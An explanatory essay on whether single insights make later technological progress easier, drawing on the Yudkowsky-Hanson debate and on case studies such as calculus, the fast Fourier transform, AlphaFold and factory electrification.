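# Whether single ideas make later technological progress much easier

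## What does it mean for one idea to make later progress easier?

New technology builds on old technology. Engineers who design an aircraft rely on metals, engines and mathematics that other people developed for other purposes, and later engineers can build on the finished aircraft. Most inventions give later engineers one more thing to build on, but a few seem to reduce the time, money or talent needed to solve a whole range of further problems.

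Historians of technology and economists both study how common such inventions are. The answer also matters for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). If a handful of ideas account for most of the progress, a field can look slow for decades and then move very fast. If progress is the sum of thousands of small gains, its pace is easier to extrapolate, and no single group is likely to get far ahead.

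### Insight, cascade and feedback cycle

In a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three ways one advance can lead to others.

An insight is general knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky's example is Newton's calculus. It lets a person use one method to find the speed of a falling body or the area under a curve, where earlier mathematicians often needed a separate trick for each.

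A cascade is a chain of different advances, each of which makes the next possible or easier. In Yudkowsky's account, settled farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing. Writing is a different kind of advance from farming, and a better plough would not have produced it.

A feedback cycle is a repeatable process whose output is also one of its inputs. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. The reaction can grow even when *k* is barely above 1, as in the first reactor, which ran at 1.0006 in Chicago in 1942.

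Yudkowsky regarded a cycle as a very regular sort of cascade, and he held that insights can cascade but are not regular enough to cycle. One insight may well lead to another, but nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful, then one three times as powerful. The next insight has its own difficulty, and somebody has to find it by a different route.

The same limit applies to a program that improves its own code, since it cannot make the same improvement to the same line twice. Yudkowsky concluded that such a program would not grow along the smooth, calculable curve of a uranium pile. He still thought that if improvements led to further improvements regularly enough, an observer taking a broad view could ask what their average *k* was. This quantity is looser than the physicist's *k*, which barely changes from one minute to the next in a reactor, because it could fall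 as researchers use up the easy ideas or rise as their tools get better.

Cascades also make history harder to interpret, because a search that moves at a constant pace can produce sudden-looking results if each find happens to lie close to a better one. Yudkowsky guessed that one adaptation led to the next in the human line, while chimpanzees never began such a cascade, and that natural selection worked at the same speed throughout.

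### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that an idea made progress easier may mean any of four things. The idea may have caused a level jump, which is a sudden gain on some measure of performance, whatever happens to the rate of progress afterwards. It may have caused a slope change, which is a lasting change in that rate. It may have reduced the effort needed to solve one class of problems, or the effort needed for all later research. These effects are easy to confuse because they often occur together, though they don't have to.

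Take an invented case. Solar stills, which turn sea water into fresh water, yield 100 litres a day, and 20 engineers work on improving them. Each problem takes one engineer one year, and each solution adds 0.1 litre, so the yield rises by 2 litres a year. Now consider four separate events:

- A chemist finds a coating that adds 40 litres at a stroke.
- A new funder pays for 20 more engineers.
- A theory of how salt crusts form halves the cost of crust problems, which are 4 of each year's 20. The employer is content with 20 solutions a year and moves the 2 spare engineers to other work.
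- Design software halves the cost of every problem, in the same year that the remaining problems become twice as hard.

| Event | Yield after 1 year | Yield after 5 years | Engineers | What the event changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 110 | 20 | Nothing |
| Coating | 142 | 150 | 20 | Level |
| New funder | 104 | 120 | 40 | Slope |
| Theory of salt crusts | 102 | 110 | 18 | Cost of one class of problems |
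| Design software | 102 | 110 | 20 | Cost of all later research |

The coating greatly increases the yield but doesn't make any later problem easier to solve. The size of the jump is measured against the trend before it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate a jump equals, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The yield rose by 42 litres in one year, which would have taken 21 years at the old rate, so the coating counts as a discontinuity of 20 years.

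The yields in the last two rows match those of a world in which nothing happened. Without the design software, the yield would have risen by only 1 litre a year, to 105. Someone who saw only the yield curve would therefore miss an invention that doubled the productivity of the whole field. They could just as easily credit a brilliant idea for the new funder's results, which came from a larger payroll. Finding out whether an idea made research more productive requires looking at the inputs to the research as well as its output.

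Software that makes every problem easier to solve also helps with crust problems. Its benefit lasts longer than that of a theory of crusts, which is useless once the crust problems run out.

It takes time to tell a jump from a change of slope. AI Impacts assumed a faster trend only after two surprising data points in a row. In economics, the distinction can take longer to make. Jones (2002) describes "level effects", in which growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving income permanently higher. Partway through, this looks like a change of slope.

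### Lumpiness

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised the issue in reply to Yudkowsky's post. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson accepted the definition of an insight but added that some insights help with far more problems than others. He guessed that their scope follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones.

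If the sizes of insights follow a power law, how lumpy progress is depends on the exponent. In the simplest version, the share of insights larger than size *s* is proportional to *s* raised to the power −*a*. The largest 1% of insights supply about 5% of the total if *a* is 3, and about two thirds if *a* is 1.1.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that big insights usually need many small, matching ones before they are of much use. If so, a field's performance can improve fairly smoothly even when some of its ideas are much bigger than others, because the benefit of a big idea comes gradually as people work out the details.

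### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky's three-way distinction was part of a longer argument with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between June and December 2008. They disagreed about what would happen once an AI system could improve its own design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant that one system would pull far ahead of everything else.

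His argument combined insight with feedback. Science already feeds on science, he wrote, but the human brain has stayed the same since the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could change the system that makes the discoveries. He also expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those without, and AI systems to make a jump of their own once they could do AI theory. Hanson later restated the scenario in his book *The Age of Em*. In the passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in software architecture, and the rest of the scenario follows from it.

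Hanson thought it unlikely that a single idea would make later progress much easier, and his best historical case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had deliberately tried to create a feedback cycle, and had foreseen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and as far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. He concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought Engelbart's feedback cycle was never really complete, because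 the tools didn't change their users' brains.

Hanson expected substantial change, and Yudkowsky took him to be extrapolating to a world economy that doubled every month. But Hanson argued that the gains would be spread over many groups, as they increasingly had been in the transitions to farming and industry. Lumpiness matters here because quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson listed among the factors that widen the gap between competitors. The same list includes an opposing factor, that rivals copy the best design when information leaks. A very large insight that everyone learned within a month would make progress abrupt without concentrating it in one group.

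In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post written after a live rematch, Hanson narrowed the disagreement mainly to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that architecture can matter a great deal. Hanson attributed the gap to culture, which lets people accumulate one another's discoveries and which pays off only past a certain threshold. On his reading, the first humans, farmers and industrialists could not immediately support more people, but the population they could support began to grow faster, which in the terms used above is a change in slope without a jump in level.

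Readers of the original post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, objected to its chain reaction example. One commenter pointed out that Enrico Fermi, who ran the Chicago experiment, could use a model to predict which layer of uranium and graphite would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky had no such model for AI, and had not shown where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. Another reader added that the example made a sudden takeoff plausible, which Hanson had already granted to some degree. The objection seems right. The example shows that a regular process can change its behaviour completely when it crosses a threshold, but not how likely it is that AI research has such a threshold or is near one. The second reader also fairly noted that Hanson was fitting a rough line to a few historical events, which is also much less exact than nuclear physics.

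A better source of numbers came up in the same comments. Yudkowsky had complained that economists mostly treat productivity gains as coming from outside their models. Hanson answered that researchers in economic growth and research policy study where innovations come from. Another reader supplied the term "endogenous growth", for theories in which technological progress depends on choices inside the economy, such as how many people do research. Hanson then recommended a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on how new ideas come from combining old ones, and Yudkowsky withdrew his complaint.

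*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, that the long-run growth rate equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Returns increase because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the degree of increasing returns is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year. An idea that halves the cost of all research once changes neither number. On this theory, even the broadest insight speeds up growth only for a while, though it leaves the economy permanently larger. Growth would stay faster only if something kept research effort growing faster, which a feedback cycle might do.

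### What would tell the two views apart

Yudkowsky's view would be better supported if a few methods accounted for most of the measured improvement in AI and each worked well soon after its discovery. Hanson's would be better supported if the celebrated methods needed years of small adjustments, or became effective mostly because hardware got cheaper. Hanson told AI Impacts that he could change his view if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

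How quickly rivals catch up after a breakthrough is evidence about the local part of Yudkowsky's claim. A growing lead would support that part, but if rivals caught up within months, that would count against it, however large the breakthrough was.

Feedback is harder to judge from past progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which assesses the case for a jump near human-level AI, observes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate anything. It says the argument would be stronger with quantitative models that are based on present relationships between the parts of the loop and imply very fast growth. A smooth record cannot settle the matter by itself, because most of it comes from years when people did the research and the loop had not closed. Decades of small gains are therefore stronger evidence against large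 undiscovered insights than against a loop that nobody has yet closed. To judge the loop, researchers have to measure how much additional research each improvement in AI makes possible, and how much further improvement that research yields.

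## When has one idea cut the cost of solving many problems?

An insight saves time by replacing many separate solutions with one general method. Suppose each problem in a field takes 10 days to solve with its own trick, while a general method takes 95 days to learn and then half a day per problem. Both approaches take 100 days for 10 problems, but for 100 problems the separate tricks take 1,000 days and the general method takes 145.

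The work a method saves therefore depends on how many problems people actually face, and one found too late can save little. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* contains a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually their special cases cover almost everything they meet, so general addition would no longer give a creature any advantage.

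### Calculus

Mathematicians of the early 1600s wanted to find the area beneath a curve and the slope of its tangent, the straight line that just touches it at a point. They usually needed a new argument for each kind of curve.

Bonaventura Cavalieri, a professor in Bologna, treated an area as a collection of parallel lines and compared the lines in one figure with those in another. In modern notation, he found that the area under *y* = *x*ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1). He worked out one power at a time, using earlier results to get later ones, and had reached the ninth by 1647.

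Pierre de Fermat found a single argument that gives the area under *y* = *x*ⁿ between 0 and 1 for every positive whole number *n*. He divided the base at the points 1, *r*, *r*², *r*³, …, where *r* is slightly less than 1, and stood a rectangle on each piece. Their areas form a geometric series that adds up to 1/(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ). As *r* approaches 1, each of the *n* + 1 terms in the denominator approaches 1, so the total approaches 1/(*n* + 1). Fermat extended the argument to fractional and negative powers, but it fails for *y* = 1/*x*, where every rectangle has the same area.

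John Wallis reached the same formula by arithmetic in Oxford in 1656. For squares, he divided 0² + 1² by 1² + 1² and got 1/2, then divided 0² + 1² + 2² by 2² + 2² + 2² and got 5/12. As he added terms, the answer was always 1/3 plus a remainder that shrank towards zero. He tried a few other powers and then assumed the pattern continued. All this work concerned one family of curves, and the sine curve needed a different argument, which Gilles de Roberval had supplied in the 1630s.

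Slopes needed other tricks, such as Fermat's method of moving a tiny distance *e* along the base. On the curve *y* = *x*², the height rises from *x*² to *x*² + 2*xe* + *e*². Dividing the rise by *e* gives 2*x* + *e*, and dropping the leftover *e* gives a slope of 2*x*. This method was quick for simple powers, but if a formula was full of roots and fractions, people first had to clear them away, which could take pages of algebra.

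Isaac Newton in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Leibniz about ten years later, replaced these tricks with a short list of rules. The rules give the slope of a sum, a product, a quotient or a function inside another function if one knows the slopes of the parts. A student can use them to find the slope of *x*²√(1 + *x*³) in a couple of lines without knowing what the curve looks like. In the title of his 1684 paper, Leibniz advertised that fractions and irrational quantities do not hinder his method.

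The rules also helped with areas. Widening the region under a curve by a thin strip increases its area by the height of the curve times the width of the strip. The area therefore grows at a rate equal to the height, so it can be found by finding a function whose slope is that height. The slope of *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1) is *x*ⁿ, and that one line replaces Cavalieri's nine results, Fermat's rectangles and Wallis's sums. The slope of −cos *x* is sin *x*, which gives the area under Roberval's curve too.

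Isaac Barrow and James Gregory had already proved geometrical versions of the link between slopes and areas. Newton and Leibniz turned it into a procedure that people could apply to a new curve without a new proof. Most of the reduction in effort came from this procedure, but it relied on special cases that mathematicians had worked out over decades.

### The fast Fourier transform

Calculus gave mathematicians answers they could not get before, whereas the fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduced the arithmetic needed for a calculation they already knew how to do.

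Engineers often describe a signal, such as a second of recorded sound, as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If they have measured the signal at *N* evenly spaced moments, the discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of each of *N* waves. The strength of wave *k* is

X(*k*) = *x*₀ + *x*₁*w*ᵏ + *x*₂*w*²ᵏ + … , with one term for each of the *N* measurements,

where *w* is a complex number whose *N*th power is 1. Each strength takes about *N* multiplications and there are *N* of them, so the direct method takes about *N*² operations.

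The FFT saves work by splitting the measurements into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones and transforming each half separately. Call the results E(*k*) and O(*k*). Then

X(*k*) = E(*k*) + *w*ᵏO(*k*) and X(*k* + *N*/2) = E(*k*) − *w*ᵏO(*k*).

Each half-sized result contributes to two of the final answers but only has to be computed once. The same method works on the halves, then on the quarters, and so on down to single measurements. This takes log₂*N* rounds of splitting, and recombining the results of each round takes about *N* operations, so the total is about *N* log₂*N*.

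| Measurements | Direct method | FFT | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 4-fold |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 10,240 | 102-fold |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 1.1 trillion | 21 million | 52,000-fold |

A computer doing a million operations a second would take almost 13 days to calculate the largest of these transforms by the direct method, and 21 seconds with the FFT. The saving grows with the size of the problem, as it does with the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models.

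The class of problems is large because many calculations use a Fourier transform, including those for filtering sound, compressing images, multiplying very long numbers and solving equations for heat flow. *The FFT* (2000), a survey article, cites a textbook by E. Oran Brigham that lists 77 applications, and notes that the list is incomplete.

The FFT was a one-time jump in efficiency, and four decades of work on the algorithm after 1965 brought much smaller gains. The simplest version takes about 5*N* log₂*N* additions and multiplications of real numbers. By 1968 a better version took about 4*N* log₂*N*, and in 2007 Steven Johnson and Matteo Frigo published one that took about 3.8*N* log₂*N*, roughly a quarter fewer than the simplest version.

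### A method of inventing

Some methods are useful mainly for producing further inventions. The standard example is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches called "the invention of a method of inventing" in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Breeders fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for several generations until they have pure lines, then cross selected lines. The seed from a good cross grows into unusually vigorous plants.

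No single hybrid did well everywhere. A variety bred for Iowa was of little use in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the process for each region, and seed companies began with the regions where they expected to earn the most. Once suitable seed was available, Iowa farmers went from planting it on 10% of their corn acreage to 90% in about four years. Alabama reached 10% about a decade after Iowa. The method made each new variety cheaper to develop, but breeders still had to do that work, which fits Hanson's point that a big insight usually needs many small ones to go with it.

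The economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern later used Griliches's phrase in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019) to distinguish technologies that change how people do research from technologies that many industries use. Industrial robots, for example, can be widely useful without helping people make discoveries. They argued that deep learning might belong in both groups.

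### What two new tools did to later research

Histories of successful ideas cannot show how much research would have happened without those ideas. Scientists who take up a new tool may already have been doing well, and the tool may appear just as its field becomes fashionable. Economists therefore look for a tool that became available unexpectedly, and compare the people or problems it affected with similar ones it did not.

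Microsoft's Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for a games console, is a good example because Microsoft did not intend it as a research tool. It went on sale on 4 November 2010. An electronics company offered a prize to the first person to publish software connecting it to other devices, and a Spanish student won a week later, on the day he bought his Kinect. Computer scientists could then capture movement in three dimensions without writing their own software to interpret camera images. Earlier 3D cameras had cost $10,000 to $20,000 and still needed a lot of custom programming.

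*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) followed computer scientists and electrical engineers for four years before and four years after the launch, and matched each researcher who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. Researchers who had worked on motion sensing before 2010 published 9% more than expected from their matches' output, and those who took up the subject only afterwards published 65% more. The newcomers' average output rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02.

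The 65% is probably too high an estimate of the Kinect's effect on a typical outsider. Furman and Teodoridis identified the newcomers by their publications on motion sensing after the launch, and people who are about to write more papers of any kind are more likely to write one on a new subject. The newcomers also published 36% more on other topics. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as a wider benefit of the tool, citing a researcher on sound waves who went on to detect seizures in infants by combining audio and video. But the same increase would appear if the newcomers were researchers whose careers were taking off. However, the gap between the groups opened only after the launch, which is evidence against a trend already under way.

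*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis 2018) found that teams relied less on motion-sensing specialists once the Kinect made the technology cheap. Specialists from other areas joined, usually through collaborators with broad knowledge. An insight can reduce the training a problem requires, as well as the time, and so bring in people who would not otherwise have tried it.

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists need the shape to understand what a protein does, and finding it by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Up to 2016, the winning programs in a blind prediction contest held every two years rarely scored above 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges considered equal to an experiment.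 In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures in a free database, and a year later the database covered nearly every known protein, more than 200 million in all.

Biologists kept doing the experiments and used the predictions to make them easier. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline. In X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, biologists record a pattern of scattered X-rays and work backwards to the structure that produced it. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure, but for unusual proteins there often wasn't one. For proteins unlike any that scientists had solved, just under half of crystallographers had used this shortcut, and the share rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold 2.

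Hill and Stein then looked at protein research other than papers on structure itself, using 546,646 proteins and papers from 2017 to 2024. About 8% of the proteins in a large curated database already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. For the others, the prediction was often the first structural information available. Basic research on these previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by up to 40% in Hill and Stein's widest range of estimates.

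This is strong evidence that easier access to protein structures changed what biologists studied, but weaker evidence that they discovered more overall. The comparison would show the same rise if biologists had moved their time from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The solved proteins also started with 9 to 18 times as many papers, so Hill and Stein had to assume that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate.

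*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar shift among the experimenters. The share of their projects that dealt with novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold 2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence and among papers that cited AlphaFold, with no clear break in the trend among papers that did not cite it.

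Sun and his co-authors explain the direction of the shift by the ratio of a project's chance of success with the tool to its chance without it. If the ratio is highest for familiar targets, researchers move towards those. The older crystallographic shortcut had this effect, since it required a related protein whose structure was already solved. If the ratio is highest for unfamiliar targets, researchers move towards those instead, as they seem to have done with AlphaFold 2. The Kinect results fit the same explanation, because the newcomers were the least able to capture motion without it.

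Studies that compare users with non-users tend to give larger numbers. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2 directly or indirectly, and estimated that 218,000 used elements of it in their methods. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the same analysis as finding that users submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the work, but Innovation Growth Lab controlled the method and the report. More importantly, these findings are associations. Total experimental output stayed roughly level, and Hill and Stein cite other research in which the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt the program. Part of the 40% difference is therefore probably because users were already more productive.

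AlphaFold 2 also did much less than the Kinect to bring different specialists together. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 692 structural biologists who adopted AlphaFold with 2,822 who did not. Adoption raised collaboration with computer scientists by 0.48% and had no measurable effect on collaboration with other fields. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simplified tools and tutorials let biologists use the program on their own.

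### Would someone else have found it?

Versions of the FFT go back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published the algorithm in 1965, and Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, recalled that people at first regarded it as entirely new. The publicity then brought the earlier versions to light.

Gauss had worked out the method around 1805 to calculate the orbits of asteroids from evenly spaced observations. In one example he split 12 observations into groups of 3 and 4, which reduces the main part of the work from 144 operations to 12 × (3 + 4) = 84. Saving about 40% was useful for someone calculating by hand, but modest. His account was in Latin and did not appear in print until 1866, after his death.

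In 1942 the physicists Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos used a related method to analyse X-ray measurements. They reported that finding 8 coefficients by hand took 10 minutes and finding 64 took 140 minutes. The work in the direct method grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so if 8 had also taken 10 minutes, 64 would have taken over ten hours. Even so, few people took notice. Gauss's idea became important, and the 52,000-fold reduction in work became possible, only when computers gave people digital signals to analyse and transforms with thousands or millions of points to calculate.

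Newton and Leibniz found calculus independently within about ten years of each other. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Four astronomers discovered sunspots around 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the parts an invention needs and enough able people, someone will make it.

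Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one person, in detail. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that even discoveries with one known author are multiples in principle, because other scientists often drop their own work when they learn that someone has beaten them to it. He still thought great scientists were important. He pointed out that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, and that it took 30 other people to match those contributions. On this view, a genius is someone who makes early the discoveries that many others would have made between them.

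Chance could also explain why several people make the same discovery. In 1963, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples, where more than one person can reach for the same apple. By chance, about 368 apples will be chosen by one person and 264 by two or more. Merton's collection happens to contain 264 multiples as well.

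| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Random picking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

Price's model fits closely for two, three and four discoverers. It also undermines the claim that discoveries are inevitable, because multiples are common in the model even though another 368 apples, more than a third of the possible discoveries, stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed this argument with a larger collection. But Price's model predicts too few cases with six or more discoverers, which suggests that some discoveries were much easier than others to make at a particular moment.

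Critics also doubt that the people on these lists discovered the same thing. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised this objection in 1959 about the conservation of energy. He found that a dozen or so pioneers had started from different problems and reached noticeably different statements. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus were closer to each other, but not equally easy to use. British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for over a century while mathematicians on the Continent moved ahead with Leibniz's. In 1812 a group of Cambridge students founded a society to bring in the Continental version.

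The lists make it less likely that any one inventor was indispensable. Europe would have had calculus without Newton, since Leibniz published first. But they are much weaker evidence about whether the idea mattered, because a rule that saves pages of algebra does so whoever finds it. Yudkowsky's claim that one AI system could pull far ahead depends on how long others would take to find the same insight. A ten-year gap, like the one between Newton and Leibniz, would be a very long lead in a field where he expected the decisive changes to take weeks or hours.

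### Where the savings stop

Every insight applies to a limited class of problems, and finding the limits can take a long time. The rules of calculus give the slope of any formula built from standard functions, but they do not always give a formula for the area under its curve. In the 1830s Joseph Liouville proved that some simple-looking functions have no such area formula. One of them is e to the power −*x*², the curve behind the normal distribution in statistics, so people who need that area use tables or numerical methods. The Kinect worked poorly in bright sunlight. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, but biologists often want to know its shape when bound to a drug or another protein. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids the program placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

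Even on problems that an idea helps solve, the parts of the work it doesn't help with soon take up most of the time. If a Fourier transform takes 90% of a program's running time, making the transform 52,000 times faster makes the program only about 10 times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before. An idea that removes a fraction *f* of the work in a project can make the project at most 1/(1 − *f*) times faster, so eliminating half of the work can only double a team's speed.

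Drug development has many steps of this kind and usually takes 10 to 15 years. Researchers have to show that a protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that binds to it, test the molecule in animals and then run clinical trials. Knowing the protein's structure helps mainly with the early steps. Scientists published the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989, but regulators did not approve the first drug to block it until 1995, even though they had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic.

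As an early sign of new drugs, Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no increase in such tests on proteins with previously unsolved structures in the three years after AlphaFold 2. They suggest that scientists first need to learn more about what these proteins do. The estimate is noisy, and companies keep many of their tests private, so the study may have missed an increase. Basic research did respond within those three years, and one would expect it to respond first if a lack of biological knowledge is now holding drug research back.

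An insight may also use up the problems it makes easy. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the nouns in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers and treated each established noun as an idea. The number of ideas in use rose after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that revived neural networks, and again after the Transformer in 2017. Both times, the number later fell below the level where it had seemed to be settling, and it fell more steeply after the Transformer. The paper reports a similar cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold.

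These results are descriptive, and nouns represent ideas only roughly. Researchers may drop a word because they have solved the problem, or because the field has agreed on a different name for it. The result for structural biology also seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that experimenters moved towards less familiar proteins. Both could be true if biologists now study a wider range of proteins but ask a narrower range of questions about them.

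## Does each advance make the next one easier or harder?

The problems that a breakthrough makes easy eventually run out, but a breakthrough can also open up problems that nobody could work on before. Whether progress gets easier or harder over time depends on which effect is larger.

### From farming to writing

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described how farming led to specialists as well as writing. Surplus food supported cities, and cities supported specialists. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject accomplishes more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. He thought history sped up after farming mainly because of what farming led to, and he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought, especially before they had writing.

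Hanson accepted that writing was part of the cascade, but thought it historically implausible as the main cause of faster growth. He found specialisation more promising, but still struggled to see how it could have been the cause. The dates support his doubts about writing. People in the Near East were farming more than 10,000 years ago, and the earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia, is a little over 5,000 years old. If farming increased growth from the start, it did so for thousands of years without writing.

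Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what needed explaining. Hanson wanted to know why the economy grew faster, while Yudkowsky cared about how quickly people accumulated discoveries. Neither had good data. One reader of the post called the estimates of ancient populations basically worthless, and added that nomads had contributed riding, saddles and stirrups although they were few and mostly unspecialised.

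It's also unclear how reliably one step in this cascade leads to the next. Farming made writing possible and useful, but didn't always lead to it. The Inca, who had farming, cities, specialists and a large empire, kept their records on knotted cords rather than in writing.

### Electric motors in factories

Economic historians have much better records of American factories' switch to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Factories first installed electric motors in the mid-1880s. David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, and 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly two more decades to supply half of factories' mechanical power and light half of homes.

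At first, many factory owners added motors to the old arrangement. In this "group drive" system, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines. Larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how unit drive also changed factory design. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so companies could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also place machines in the order the work required. Materials moved faster, and a company could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

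For about three decades, little of this showed up in the productivity figures. American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 this rate was more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth increased in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

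A shortage of ideas was only one reason for the delay. Power from central stations became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built larger plants and extended their networks. Factory owners also had little reason to scrap buildings and steam engines that still worked. Many switched to electric power only in the investment boom of the 1920s, when they were building new factories anyway.

Besides electricity, industries shared a changing labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers changed jobs. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this new labour market. Some separate evidence supports the role of electricity. Industries that electrified more also tended to get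 more output from their capital, which a general rise in wages doesn't explain as easily.

Economists call the electric motor a general purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses, keeps improving and makes its users' research more productive. The motor fits Yudkowsky's idea of a cascade, because it made other advances possible. It also fits Hanson's view that a big idea needs many smaller ones to go with it. In 1910, the motor's effect on factory productivity was still small.

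### More ideas, more combinations

If most inventions combine older ones, every invention adds to the supply of possible inventions. A new idea can be paired with each existing one, so the eleventh idea adds 10 pairs and the 1,001st adds 1,000. The total for *n* ideas is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten ideas and 499,500 for 1,000.

Patents offer some support for this picture. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) cites a study which found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, compared with over three quarters in recent decades. More than 80% of all the technologies in the patent records still appear in new patents.

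Yet progress has not grown nearly as fast as the number of pairs, partly because most combinations are useless. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether this was the case, giving chicken ice cream as an example.

Another reason is that somebody has to test new ideas. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which Hanson recommended to Yudkowsky, Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station crossing existing plants to get better ones. He argued that growth ultimately depends less on how many potential ideas people can generate than on how many they can turn into something usable.

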